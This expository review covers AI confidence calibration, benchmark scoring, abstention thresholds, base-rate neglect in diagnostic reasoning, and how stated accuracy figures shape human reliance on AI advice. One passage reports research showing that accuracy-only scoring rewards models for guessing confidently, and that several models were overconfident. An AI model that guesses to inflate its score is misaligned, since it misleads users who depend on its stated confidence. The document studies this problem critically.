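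Temperature scaling, their remedy, is still common. It divides all the raw scores by one number, chosen using cases the network has not trained on. Dividing 4 and 0 by two, for example, lowers the confidence from 98% to 88%. The category with the highest score stays the same, so accuracy doesn't change. All the correction methods in the paper assume that later cases resemble the ones used to choose the correction. A hospital that corrected its system on screening patients and then installed it in the symptomatic clinic would violate that assumption.

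### Three ways to get confidence from a language model

A language model also calculates probabilities, but for the next piece of text. A developer can combine these into a probability for a whole answer. The result depends on wording as well as truth, because a model that assigns a fact a high probability may divide that probability among several ways of stating it. Many companies don't let outsiders see these probabilities.

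Another method is to ask the model the same question several times and count how often the answers agree. If eight out of ten answers name the same city, the confidence is 80%. This takes ten times as much computation, and it fails when the model makes the same mistake every time. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), a survey, describes an early test in which both methods gave GPT-3 better-calibrated confidence than an older type of language model had.

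The simplest method is to ask the model for a percentage. According to the same survey, these stated percentages can be more reliable than the underlying probabilities in models trained on human feedback. *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* (2026) argues, however, that a model learns from its training text how people express confidence rather than how often they are right, and that its self-assessment gets worse on unfamiliar material. The paper argues for a different kind of model, but the mechanism it describes is plausible.

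Some evidence suggests that the problem lies partly in how models report their confidence. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) found a well-calibrated signal of accuracy inside the models it studied, but the percentages the models stated followed a separate, almost unrelated internal signal. Adjusting the stated percentage to match the accuracy signal substantially reduced calibration error. *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026) used training instead. After training, most of the model's errors came with low confidence, and its accuracy did not suffer. Both results suggest that developers could make stated confidence much better than it is by default.

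### How well calibrated recent models are

ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, asked 15 models 200 multiple-choice questions, three times each, and had them state a probability with every answer. Some questions needed precise arithmetic or spatial reasoning. Others asked for a particular word from a well-known book, or for something a model could hardly know, like the colour of a certain kiosk in Madrid on a given day.

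The lowest Brier score was 0.103, for both Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, and the highest was 0.367, for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. Someone who picked one of the four options at random and always stated 25% confidence would expect to score 0.1875. Five of the 15 models did worse.

The Brier score depends on accuracy as well as calibration, though the paper treats it as a measure of calibration. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview got 82.7% of the questions right, so it would have scored 0.143 by stating 82.7% confidence every time. Its actual confidence figures lowered that score by about a quarter. A human volunteer, who had internet access and one minute per question, got 70.5% right and scored 0.105. Stating 70.5% every time would have given the volunteer 0.208, so their actual figures cut the score in half. This is a single person's result, but it suggests that the volunteer was better than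 the model at telling which answers were wrong, even though their Brier scores were almost the same.

Calibration also varied with the type of question. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite was severely overconfident on spatial puzzles and word lookups but slightly underconfident on the unknowable questions. Claude Opus 4.6 was underconfident on all four types.

Calibration errors are much larger on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 expert-written questions. Scale AI's *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025) measures calibration by squaring the gaps, averaging them and taking the square root, which gives large gaps more weight. (The first chatbot would score 7 points on this measure rather than 5.) In August 2025, the most accurate model listed got 25% of the questions right, with a calibration error of 50 points. Wikipedia's article *Humanity's Last Exam* gives Scale AI's figures for February 2026, when Gemini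 3.1 Pro Preview had 46% accuracy and also had an error of 50 points. Claude Opus 4.6 had 34% accuracy and an error of 46 points, which almost certainly means it was far too confident.

The same model was therefore underconfident on one test and very overconfident on another. The choice of questions probably explains much of this. Humanity's Last Exam includes only questions that several leading models had answered wrongly, so it favours cases in which a model has a plausible but wrong answer. Even a model that was well calibrated on ordinary questions would look overconfident on questions selected in this way. Errors in the answer key may add to the effect, since the Wikipedia article cites an outside investigation suggesting that about 30% of the answers to text-only chemistry and biology questions could be incorrect. A calibration figure from either test is therefore little help in judging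 how far to trust a chatbot on, say, drug doses. A developer who wants to make claims about its calibration there has to test the model on questions about drug doses.

### Why models guess

Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and none for anything else. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) argue in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* that this scoring rewards guessing. An answer with probability p of being right earns p points on average, while "I don't know" earns zero, so guessing scores better even when p is 1%. Developers use these scores to choose between models and training methods, so a method that makes a model admit ignorance tends to look worse. Of ten influential benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues reviewed, only one gave any credit for expressing uncertainty, and it gave little.

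They illustrate the problem with two OpenAI models and SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions.

| | GPT-5-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 16.0% | 20.6% |
| Wrong | 20.8% | 76.8% |
| No answer | 63.2% | 2.6% |
| Right, as a share of answers given | 43% | 21% |

o4-mini scored higher than GPT-5-mini on accuracy, but it gave nearly four times as many wrong answers. When the researchers told both models to make their best guess every time, GPT-5-mini got 21.8% right and o4-mini got 20.2%. GPT-5-mini's lower accuracy in the first test came from declining to answer, not from being less able to answer correctly.

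An old solution from school exams is to deduct points for wrong answers. Suppose a right answer earns 1, no answer earns 0 and a wrong answer costs L. The average score from answering is then

p − (1 − p) × L

which is positive only when p is greater than L / (1 + L). If an examiner wants models to answer only when their confidence is above some level t, setting t = L / (1 + L) and solving for L gives the penalty:

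L = t / (1 − t)

| Answer only above | Penalty for a wrong answer |
|---|---|
| 50% | 1 |
| 75% | 3 |
| 90% | 9 |
| 99% | 99 |

If a right answer earns 1 point and a wrong answer loses 3, an answer with an 80% chance of being right earns 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points on average, and one with a 70% chance loses 0.2.

Kalai and colleagues also propose stating the scoring rule in the question, which they call an open rubric, so that a model can guess when guessing is harmless and hold back when it is not. They tested this on GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 with a simple method for reducing false answers, in which each model answered a question twice and gave no answer if it judged the two responses inconsistent. Under ordinary scoring, the method lowered all four models' accuracy, with GPT-5 falling from 49% to 42%. With a penalty of 1, it raised GPT-5's score from 0.05 to 0.28.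 When the question stated the rule, the researchers adapted the method for the no-penalty case, and it then helped all four models at every penalty tested, including zero.

Without the method, all four models scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9, even though the question stated the penalty. They would have scored higher by never answering. A model with calibrated confidence that followed the rule would score at least zero on average, so these models were either overconfident or failing to adjust for the penalty.

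The experiment shows that the scoring rule can decide which method looks better, but it doesn't establish how much of the guessing in today's models comes from benchmarks. Kalai and colleagues describe another source, facts that appear only once in the training text, such as an obscure person's birthday, which a model cannot reliably learn. They also concede that real users rarely state a penalty for wrong answers. A model might learn to hold back when a prompt states the penalty and still guess when a parent asks about a rash.

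Some newer tests already penalise errors. *AA-Omniscience*, by the testing company Artificial Analysis, subtracts the percentage of wrong answers from the percentage of right ones, which is a penalty of 1 for each wrong answer. When the test launched, Artificial Analysis (2025) reported that all but three models were more likely to answer its hard questions incorrectly than correctly. The best models have improved greatly since then. On *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (Artificial Analysis, 2026), which dropped questions that had become too easy, Gemini 4 Carbon has the highest net score, 54. Claude Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy, 68%, but a net score of 46.

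The published figures imply that Claude Fable 5.1 answered roughly 68% of the questions correctly and 22% wrongly, while Gemini 4 Carbon answered about 59% correctly and 5% wrongly, and mostly declined the rest. If a right answer earns one point and a wrong answer carries no penalty, Claude Fable 5.1 is the better choice. The two models score the same when the penalty is about half a point. At a penalty of 3 points, Claude Fable 5.1 would score about 2 and Gemini 4 Carbon about 45. The models might behave differently if they knew the penalty was 3, but a buyer who cares a lot about errors would learn more from these percentages than from either ranking.

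Artificial Analysis also publishes a "hallucination rate", which is easy to misread. It is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of responses that were not correct, including refusals. Gemini 4 Carbon's rate is 11%, but about 7% of the answers it gives are wrong. Claude Fable 5.1's rate is about 69%, but about 24% of the answers it gives are wrong. A user who has just received an answer needs the percentage of given answers that are wrong.

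At least one developer now reports the trade-off between answering more questions and making more errors. According to Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5.1, the model declines fewer factual questions than Mythos 5 did and gives more right answers but also more wrong ones. Its net score is slightly lower, although accuracy alone would suggest that the model had simply improved.

### Declining and handing over

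Confidence is useful when it triggers an action, such as abstaining (giving no answer) or escalating (passing the case to a person or a stronger system). Guo and colleagues gave the example of a diagnostic network that hands control to a doctor when its confidence is low.

The right threshold depends on how bad each outcome is. If a wrong answer costs $100 and a human review costs $5, and reviewers catch every error, review is worthwhile when the chance of error is above 5%, so the system should escalate any answer with confidence below 95%. Similarly, a hospital that considers a missed tumour twenty times as bad as a false alarm should flag every scan with a tumour probability above 1/21, or about 4.8%. Both calculations assume calibrated probabilities.

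Suppose a company releases the first chatbot's answers when their confidence is at least 90% and sends the rest to staff. It would expect 10 errors among the 100 answers it releases but would get 20. It could correct for this by checking the record and treating "90%" as 80%. A similar correction would not help with the chatbot that always reports 70% confidence, because any threshold would send staff either all of its answers or none.

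Comparing confidence between systems is riskier still. Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Take the Wheel*, ran trivia tournaments in which human teams worked with AI agents that competing developers had built from various older models. On a question about which element is midway between boron and fluorine in the periodic table, one agent answered carbon with 93% confidence and another correctly answered nitrogen with 87%. When the humans and the AI agents disagreed, picking an answer by the agents' confidence worked little better than chance. A hospital or company routing cases between several systems should therefore first calibrate each one on the same cases.

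Leaving abstention to the user would be risky. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, found that people with access to AI advice almost stopped declining to answer, even though the advice was usually wrong. But a system can also abstain too readily. If it answers only the easiest 5% of questions, it may have a very low error rate and leave staff with nearly all the work, so a developer who reports the error rate among answered cases should report the share of cases answered alongside it.

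## Base-rate neglect and the formats that reduce it

A doctor can have every figure needed to work out what an alarm means and still get the answer badly wrong. The usual mistake is base-rate neglect, or giving too little weight to how common a condition is. Psychologists have studied it since the 1970s, often with word problems about medical tests. Those problems supply the same kinds of figures that a developer might publish for an AI system, so the results suggest how well readers would interpret them.

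### The mammography problem

The best-known problem goes back to a 1982 work by David Eddy. *How to Improve Bayesian Reasoning Without Instruction* (Gigerenzer and Hoffrage, 1995) gives roughly this version. Among women of forty who attend routine screening, 1% have breast cancer. A woman with breast cancer has an 80% chance of a positive mammogram, and a woman without it has a 9.6% chance. One of these women tests positive. What is the chance that she has breast cancer?

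Bayes' theorem gives 7.8%. Eddy reported that 95 out of 100 physicians put the chance between 70% and 80%, about ten times too high. Their answers were close to the test's sensitivity, which the question gave as 80%, but the woman needs to know its precision, the share of positive results that are correct. Gigerenzer, writing for the Association for Psychological Science, says that 160 gynaecologists he tested in 2007 did no better.

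Knowing the base rate does not prevent the mistake. *Overcoming Difficulties in Bayesian Reasoning* (Gigerenzer and Hoffrage, 1999) describes an AIDS counsellor talking to a man at low risk of HIV. The counsellor told him that about 0.1% of men like him had the virus, and that the test's sensitivity and specificity were both 99.9%. When the man asked what a positive result would mean, the counsellor said his chance of having HIV would be 99.9%. On the counsellor's own figures, it would be about 50%, because out of 1,000 such men, one has HIV and tests positive, and about one of the other 999 tests positive by mistake.

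### Counts instead of percentages

The 50% is easy to see when the figures are given as natural frequencies, which are counts of people from a single population. Gigerenzer and Hoffrage's 1995 paper explains why with an imaginary physician in a society without writing. She has seen 1,000 people, ten of whom had a disease. Eight of those ten had a symptom, as did 95 of the 990 without the disease. When a new patient has the symptom, she only has to divide eight by the 103 people who had it, which gives 7.8% again. She can ignore the base rate because her counts already reflect how few people were ill.

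Some counts leave out the base rate. Suppose the developer of the hospital's AI system wrote that it flags 900 of every 1,000 scans with a tumour and 90 of every 1,000 scans without one. Because the two groups are the same size, the counts don't show how rare tumours are. A reader who compared 900 with 990 would conclude that 91% of alarms are right, when the true figure in the screening programme is 9%. Lewis and Keren, whose criticism Gigerenzer and Hoffrage answered in 1999, found that people gave fewer correct answers with rescaled counts like these than with natural frequencies.

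To test the format, Gigerenzer and Hoffrage gave 15 problems to 60 students in Salzburg, none of whom knew Bayes' theorem. Each student attempted every problem twice, a week apart, in different versions. An answer counted as correct only if the number was right and the student's written working showed a valid method. Students got 16% of the problems right with the usual percentages and 46% with the equivalent natural frequencies.

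The written working also showed that, with percentages, 23% of answers repeated the sensitivity or adjusted it by up to five percentage points, so this mistake was more common than the correct answer. With natural frequencies, its share fell to 12%.

In *Using natural frequencies to improve diagnostic inferences* (1998), the same two psychologists then asked 48 physicians in Munich and Düsseldorf, with an average of 14 years' experience, about four diagnostic tests. The physicians reached the right answer in 10% of cases when the information was given as percentages and in 46% when it was given as natural frequencies. For mammography alone, the figures were 8% and 46%. Medical students improved by a similar amount in *Natural frequencies improve Bayesian reasoning in simple and complex inference tasks*, and managers improved less in *Natural frequencies facilitate diagnostic inferences of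 managers*.

| Who answered | Correct with percentages | Correct with natural frequencies |
|---|---|---|
| Students in Salzburg, 15 problems | 16% | 46% |
| Physicians, four tests | 10% | 46% |
| Medical students, four problems | 7% | 45% |
| Managers, four problems | 20% | 39% |

The problems differed between studies, so the table can't show whether physicians reason better than managers. Every group did better with the format, but still got fewer than half of the answers right.

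### Why most people still get it wrong

The average result is worse than any of these. McDowell and Jacobs (2016), in *When, Why, and for Whom Are Natural Frequency Formats Most Effective?*, pooled 90 comparisons from 30 papers and confirmed that natural frequencies help. In their full meta-analysis, published in 2017, an average of 4% of people answered correctly with probabilities and 24% with natural frequencies. Despite this sixfold increase, about three quarters of people still answered incorrectly.

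In *Why Can Only 24% Solve Bayesian Reasoning Problems in Natural Frequencies*, Weber, Binder and Krauss (2018) gave 180 students at the University of Regensburg one problem in percentages and one in natural frequencies, and asked them to write down their calculations. In 49% of the natural-frequency problems, the student converted the counts into probabilities before calculating.

| Format of the problem | Format the student calculated with | Correct |
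|---|---|---|
| Natural frequencies | Natural frequencies | 61% |
| Natural frequencies | Probabilities | 9% |
| Probabilities | Natural frequencies | 53% |
| Probabilities | Probabilities | 13% |

Weber and colleagues suspect that schooling is the cause. German pupils spend years solving such problems with probabilities, and some may feel that counting people is not proper mathematics.

The students chose their own method, so differences between those who chose counts and those who did not could explain part of the gap. This is less likely because the group with the most mathematical training used counts about as often as the rest (32% against 35%). Conversion also doesn't explain all the errors, because 39% of the answers from students who kept the counts were still wrong. Most of the students were training to teach mathematics, whereas a patient with a letter from a screening clinic may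 never try to convert anything.

Such a patient may have a more basic difficulty with numbers. Chapman and Liu (2009), in *Numeracy, frequency, and Bayesian reasoning*, gave 346 college students an 11-question test on chances and percentages, then divided them into more and less numerate groups. On a problem about prenatal screening for Down's syndrome, natural frequencies raised the share of correct answers from 1% to 27% in the more numerate group, but only from 0% to 7% in the less numerate group. The pattern was similar on a problem about drunk drivers. One common mistake with natural frequencies was to answer "90 out of 10,000", which divides the correct 90 by all the pregnant women instead of by the 189 with a positive result.

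Natural frequencies seem to be least useful to the people who most need help. Chapman and Liu cite an earlier experiment in which the format helped obstetricians with a prenatal screening problem, but not midwives, pregnant women or the women's companions.

Clearer writing makes some difference. Sirota, Navarrete and Juanchich (2024), in *When intuitive Bayesians need to be good readers*, ran seven experiments with 4,909 adults from the general population. Problems in earlier studies used phrases such as "12 of every 15 such women", which leave the reader to work out who "such women" are. The new wording named the group every time and introduced the false positives with "In addition to those 12 women", which hinted that the reader should add the two numbers. Participants did better with natural frequencies than with probabilities only when the problems used the new wording.

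A tree diagram, which divides a population into smaller and smaller groups, also helps. In *Natural frequency trees improve diagnostic efficiency in Bayesian reasoning*, 6% of answers were correct with probabilities in text, 42% with natural frequencies in text and 60% with a tree of natural frequencies. People who answered correctly took about three minutes with that tree, compared with ten for the probabilities in text.

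Developers can't rely on users to ask for the format they understand better. In *Improving patient understanding of prenatal screening tests*, almost nobody understood the results when they were given as percentages, and nearly 30% did when they were given as natural frequencies, yet people rated the two formats about equally useful.

### Two theories and a benign cyst

Psychologists still disagree about why counts help. One theory holds that human minds evolved to track how often things happen, whereas percentages became common only in the 19th century. *Good fences make for good neighbors but bad science* (Brase and Hill, 2015) defends this view. The rival theory holds that natural frequencies work because they make nested sets visible. A reader can see that the women with cancer and a positive result are a subset of all the women with a positive result. On this theory, any format that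 showed this would help just as much.

Another version of the problems in the Salzburg experiment showed the nested groups without using counts. It stated that 0.8% of women have both cancer and a positive result, and that 10.3% have a positive result. Students got 28% of these problems right, compared with 16% when the problems used the usual percentages and 50% when they gave the same two figures as counts. Showing the nested groups therefore seems to help, and using counts seems to help further.

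Brase and Hill add evidence from problems with the ambiguous phrase "chances out of 100". Readers who took it to mean a count of people did better than those who took it to mean one person's probability, although the numbers were identical. Chapman and Liu doubt that an ability shaped by evolution would mainly help the more numerate. But someone could be good at learning from experience and still struggle with a written problem, which weakens this objection. Sirota and colleagues note that people often reason well when they see cases one at a time.

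The dispute matters less for designing a display because, under both theories, the display should use whole numbers from one population, arranged to show clearly that the smaller group is part of the larger one.

Another approach is to explain why false alarms happen. Sirota and colleagues describe an experiment by Krynski and Tenenbaum (2007), in which more people solved the mammography problem when it mentioned that a benign cyst could cause a positive result. A plausible reason is that the cyst gives readers a second explanation to weigh against cancer, while a false-positive rate alone is easy to forget. Later attempts to improve answers this way have had mixed results. Still, a hospital that knew cysts caused many of its AI system's false alarms would lose little by adding a sentence that says so.

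### Advice from a skewed model

A model can also pick up the wrong base rate from its training data. In *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI*, von Felten, Schöning and colleagues (2025) studied what happens when such a model advises people who may neglect base rates themselves. They trained two models to judge from ten symptoms whether a patient had a cold, influenza or dengue fever. One model's training data had equal numbers of each disease. The other model's data was about 90% dengue cases, as might happen if a developer collected it during an outbreak. This skewed model was 95% accurate on its own training data but only 73% accurate on a test set with similar numbers of all three diseases. The balanced model was 82% accurate on the same test set.

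Forty-six adults in the UK each diagnosed 120 invented patients, 60 with advice from each of two models. They had read that colds were extremely common, influenza was common, and dengue was so rare that Europe had reported only six locally acquired cases. For each patient, they made a diagnosis, saw the model's advice, and could then revise their diagnosis. The researchers chose the cases so that each model was right exactly half the time.

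According to the paper's regression, setting aside changes over time, participants diagnosed dengue in about 25% of cases before they saw any advice. The balanced model's advice lowered this to about 22%, and the skewed model's advice raised it to about 34%. Over time, participants became more likely to choose dengue before seeing advice when they worked with the skewed model, and less likely when they worked with the balanced one. Von Felten and colleagues interpret this as two biases reinforcing each other. On their account, people who give too little weight to the rarity of dengue come to associate vague symptoms with it after repeated dengue advice, and then make a worse initial guess about the next patient.

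When participants' first diagnosis was wrong and the skewed model's was right, they switched to its answer only 12% of the time, compared with 55% for the balanced model. Many had probably noticed how often the skewed model suggested dengue and begun to ignore its advice. The skewed training data was thus associated with both over-diagnosis of dengue and rejection of correct advice.

It is debatable whether participants neglected the base rate. The paper concludes that they largely did not in the case of dengue, since they chose it less often than a cold. Yet dengue's 25% share of the choices is very high for a disease with six local cases on a continent, particularly as the researchers had picked symptoms that did not clearly distinguish the three illnesses. Participants may also have reasoned that a study offering dengue as an answer would include some patients with it, and about a third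 of the patients in the test set did have it. Anyone who took the stated base rates seriously would have scored badly, so some of the "correct" advice that participants rejected may have been sensible for someone in Europe to reject.

Before collecting the data, von Felten and colleagues predicted the difference in how people relied on the two models, and it was large, so it is probably real. Their analysis of the biases reinforcing each other was exploratory, and it appears to treat 11,040 diagnoses from 46 people as independent, which would make the results look more certain than they are. They also acknowledge that participants may have anchored on whatever the model suggested. This experiment alone does not establish the gradual drift towards dengue, but the drift is worth testing with clinicians and real patients.

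### Giving the answer instead of its ingredients

In the word problems, people have to calculate something that a computer could calculate for them. A developer who knows the sensitivity, specificity and base rate can calculate the precision and display "9% of alarms are right" on the screen. It seems unreasonable to make physicians work out that figure themselves if they fail nine times in ten when given percentages and more than half the time when given natural frequencies.

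None of the experiments above compared readers who were given the precision with readers who had to calculate it, so the case for stating it is partly an inference. Chapman and Liu describe a related study in which adults compared hospitals by their staffing levels. Less numerate people chose better when the information gave nurses per 100 patients, where higher is better, than when it gave patients per nurse. They only had to understand the number they were given, whereas the mammography problem also requires a calculation. Removing that calculation should therefore help the people whom natural frequencies help least.

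Precision alone can still mislead. A patient who reads that only 9% of alarms are right may decide to ignore hers, although her chance of having a tumour has risen from 1% to 9%. The display should give the chance of a tumour both before and after the result.

A more serious objection is that precision changes with the population. If the clinic for patients with symptoms kept displaying the screening programme's 9% instead of its own 53%, its doctors might let a patient who more likely than not has a tumour wait for months. Lewis and Keren favoured percentages partly for this reason. They expected a test's sensitivity and false-positive rate to stay fairly stable, so a reader would need only the base rate of a new group of patients to work out the precision for that group.

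This is a good reason to publish sensitivity and specificity for whoever sets up the system, but it does little to justify leaving the calculation to each doctor. The physicians in the experiments had the correct base rate and still got the answer wrong. Sensitivity and specificity also vary more than Lewis and Keren assumed. Gigerenzer and Hoffrage point out in their reply that mammography detects a smaller share of cancers in younger women, who are also less likely to have cancer. They add that the best threshold for a positive result depends partly on the base rate, so clinics with different patients may have reason to choose different thresholds. A doctor who calculated correctly from the published rates could therefore still get a somewhat wrong answer.

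It would be better to give each reader the answer as counts for their own population. In the screening programme, the system could display: "Of every 1,000 people screened here, about 10 have a tumour. The system flags about 98 people, and 9 of those 98 have a tumour." In the clinic, it could display: "Of every 1,000 patients here, about 100 have a tumour. The system flags about 171 patients, and 90 of those 171 have a tumour." Both messages include the base rate and spare the reader the calculation. Adding the percentage may help, because Chapman and Liu cite evidence that less numerate people judge a risk of "10 out of 100" to be larger than one of "10%".

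In *Bayesian reasoning for overcoming over-reliance in AI-assisted decision making*, Mikhaylova, Turchi and colleagues propose asking the user for the base rate. They argue that over-reliance on AI is often a form of base-rate neglect, in which people mistake the system's sensitivity for the chance that its suggestion is right. In their design, users first estimate the probability of a diagnosis. The system then shows its suggestion, combines it with the user's estimate using Bayes' theorem, and provides a slider to show how the result changes with that estimate.

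The paper presents a prototype but doesn't test whether it helps. A radiologist who has already looked at the scan might enter 40% as the prior probability because of a suspicious shadow. If the AI system flagged the scan because of the same shadow, the formula would count that evidence twice and give too high a probability. Using a base rate from the hospital's own records would avoid this.

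## What laypeople do with a stated accuracy or error rate

A developer may give ordinary users only one figure for the whole system, such as "91% accurate", or a general warning that it can make mistakes. These statements are easier to understand than the mammography problem because they require no calculation. They are useful only if they help people follow the system when it is right and overrule it when it is wrong.

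### The most that one figure can do

Suppose a user gets 70% of cases right alone and an AI system gets 80% right. If the user accepts the same share of the system's right and wrong outputs, and judges the remaining cases as well as usual, then

user's accuracy = share accepted × 80% + (1 − share accepted) × 70%

Suppose a system gets 80% of cases right and a user working alone gets 70% right, whether or not the system is right. If the user can't tell the system's right outputs from its wrong ones, the best policy is to accept everything, which gives 80%. If the system got only 60% right, the best policy would be to ignore it. A stated accuracy can help the user choose between these policies if they also have a fair idea of their own accuracy, but it can't raise the result above 80%. To do better, the user has to accept right outputs more often than wrong ones. For example, a user who accepted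 90% of the right outputs and 40% of the wrong ones, and decided the remaining cases alone, would get 86% of cases right.

People told that an AI system is usually right may still reject its correct answers, which is called under-reliance. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) describes an experiment in which participants were told that a system had been right about 76% of the time. On a difficult set of cases, they got 37.0% right alone and 49.8% after seeing the system's answers. They would have scored about 76% by copying every answer, if the system did as well in the experiment as it had before. Adding explanations of the answers did not help (48.8%). The reported statistics imply only about 27 participants, so these percentages are rough, but the shortfall is large.

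### "80% correct" and "20% wrong"

People often react differently to a success rate and the equivalent failure rate, such as 80% accuracy and 20% error. Earlier experiments testing this with automated aids have had mixed results. According to Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, Lacson and colleagues found in 2005 that the wording changed how much people used a diagnostic aid. Kim and Song later found no difference between the two wordings, both of which made people trust an AI system less than if they had no figure at all.

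Vicente and Matute tried both wordings on 175 university students, who played clinicians looking for an invented disease. Each tissue sample contained dark and light cells, and the diagnosis depended on which colour was more common. For the first 60 samples, a simulated AI system showed the label "positive" or "negative" above the image. It mislabelled ten samples, all with 40% dark cells and 60% light ones. The students then judged 25 more samples without the AI.

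Some students read beforehand that 20% of the system's recommendations were wrong, some read that 80% were correct, and the rest read no figure. (The true error rate was 16.7%, which the researchers rounded.) These are the students' error rates on the kind of sample that the system always got wrong:

| What students read | Errors with the AI system | Errors after it was off |
|---|---|---|
| "20% … are wrong" | 13% | 7% |
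| "80% … are correct" | 20% | 13% |
| No figure | 29% | 19% |

The order is what the researchers predicted, but their tests support a weaker claim than their conclusion that emphasising errors protects people better than emphasising accuracy. In the second half of the assisted samples, students who had read "20% wrong" made significantly fewer errors than students with no figure, while students who had read "80% correct" did not. The two wordings did not differ significantly from each other at any point. No two groups differed significantly after the system was off, so the experiment is weak evidence that the wording stops people from learning to repeat a system's errors.

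The warning did no apparent harm on the five kinds of sample that the system got right, where all three groups did about equally well. However, the task was easy enough for students to check the system by looking at the cells, which a patient with a photograph of a mole cannot do.

### How people weigh a percentage

At the end, Vicente and Matute asked the students how often the system had been wrong. The average answer was 27% among those who had read "20% wrong" and 35% among those who had read "80% correct". Students given no figure answered 22% on average, the closest to the actual error rate.

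Research on gambling offers a possible explanation. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman found that people choosing between gambles act as though high probabilities were lower than stated and low ones were higher. In 1992 they described the pattern with a probability weighting function:

w(p) = p^γ / [p^γ + (1 − p)^γ]^(1/γ)

Here p is the stated probability, w(p) is the weight it receives in the decision, and γ sets the amount of distortion. When γ is 1, people take the probability at face value. For gambles that could win money, Tversky and Kahneman estimated γ at 0.61, which gives these weights:

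| Stated probability | Weight in the decision |
|---|---|
| 5% | 13% |
| 20% | 26% |
| 80% | 61% |
| 95% | 79% |

If people treated a stated accuracy like the odds of a bet, they would act as though a system with 95% accuracy were right 79% of the time, and as though a 5% error rate were 13%. They would also treat 80% as 61% and 20% as 26%, so a system with 80% accuracy would seem to be right 61% of the time to someone told its accuracy, but 74% of the time to someone told its error rate.

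The students' estimates resemble this pattern. Those who had read "80% correct" thought the system was right about 65% of the time, and those who had read "20% wrong" thought 73%. The match may be a coincidence, since the function describes choices rather than beliefs, the estimates varied widely, and the students had watched the system for 60 samples before they answered. It also doesn't explain how they acted, because the group with the lower estimate followed the system's wrong advice somewhat more often (20% against 13%), though that gap could be chance. People's estimates of a system's error rate are therefore a poor guide to whether they will catch its errors.

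### A general warning

Many developers give no figure and say only that the system can make mistakes. Vicente and Matute tested this kind of warning in two further experiments with people recruited online. Some participants read that AI systems "are not infallible" and can be biased, while those without the warning read only that AI can help reduce human error. The last experiment added a group that never had AI support. As before, the table gives errors on the kind of sample that the system always got wrong.

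| Participants | First 60 samples | Later samples, no AI |
|---|---|---|
| 198 people: warned | about 17% | about 14% |
| 198 people: not warned | about 30% | about 28% |
| 243 people: warned | 32% | 15% |
| 243 people: not warned | 35% | 24% |
| 243 people: never had AI | 4% | 6% |

The warning roughly halved the errors among the 198 people. Among the 243, it made no significant difference while the system was on. Once the system was off, only the people who had not read the warning still made significantly more errors than people who had never used the system. Vicente and Matute take this as evidence that the warning protects later decisions. It may, but the warned and unwarned groups did not differ significantly from each other at that stage.

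People who never had AI support made an error on only 4% of the samples in question, so the task itself was not the problem. In both groups with AI support, more than 80% of people said they had noticed errors, and on average they estimated the error rate at about 20%, close to the true 16.7%. They still followed the system on about a third of the samples it got wrong, even though they knew roughly how often it was wrong.

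One plausible reason is that the label appeared with the sample. These samples were also fairly close to an even split, so a person who was unsure about the colours saw an unqualified "positive" right above them. The warning gave no reason to distrust that label more than the other 59.

AI support did reduce errors on the mirror-image samples (40% dark instead of 60%), where the system was right, from 13% to 5% or less. But over all 60 samples, people with the system made errors on about 6% and people without it on about 3%. Since the system was right 83% of the time and people without it were right 97% of the time, the formula above implies that people should have ignored its advice. They might have realized this from a stated accuracy of 83% if they had also known their own accuracy, which hardly any display provides.

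*The Transparency Trap* (2026), an exploratory study of disclaimers attached to written advice, also suggests that people still place a good deal of trust in advice that carries a disclaimer. Across 378 ratings, trust averaged 3.94 out of 5 and was generally high whichever disclaimer people saw. Participants said the disclaimers influenced them moderately. These ratings are opinions about the advice and do not show whether anyone acted on bad advice.

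### False alarms and misses

Vicente and Matute also expected people to care which kind of error the system made. The system made only false positives for half the participants and only false negatives for the other half. A person who thinks a missed disease is worse than a false alarm should be more willing to overrule a wrong "negative".

Neither experiment found a significant difference, and the type of error did not significantly change the effect of the warning. But people followed the false positives somewhat more in both experiments, and the difference in the larger one was close to significant (p = 0.06), so a modest effect could easily exist. The participants were also laypeople judging invented patients. They had nothing at stake in either kind of mistake and were never asked whether they thought one was worse, so the result is weak evidence of how a patient would treat a real all-clear.

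### One system with three labels

The effect of a stated accuracy is easiest to isolate when only the label changes and the system stays the same. *Understanding the influence of design-related factors on human–AI teaming* (Kokje, Lermer and colleagues, 2026) did this with 94 participants from German universities, who judged whether two photographs showed the same man. They saw 192 pairs in four blocks, one of them without AI support. In the other three, the same face-matching software gave a prediction for every pair and was right on about 93% of them, but its accuracy was shown as 95%, 70% or unknown, depending on the block. Participants believed these were three different systems.

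Their average performance was best when the accuracy was labelled "unknown", and the paper's abstract reports this as the largest improvement, but none of the differences between labels was significant. Compared with having no AI support, the odds of a correct answer were 36% higher with the "unknown" label, 34% higher with the 95% label and 19% higher with the 70% label. The experiment suggests that showing the accuracy makes little difference, at least for a system that is usually right, and it does not show that hiding it helps.

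The fitted model hints at why. It implies roughly these chances of a correct answer for a typical participant and a typical pair:

| Stated accuracy | When the software was right | When it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 95% | 73% |
| 70% | 94% | 79% |
| Unknown | 95% | 80% |

The 70% label seems to have made people more willing to overrule the software than the 95% label did. Over the whole set, in which the software was right on 178 pairs and wrong on 14, a person shown the 70% label would have corrected about one more wrong prediction and overruled nearly two more right ones. With only 14 wrong predictions, these differences were not significant either, but their direction is what one would expect from a figure that applies equally to every output.

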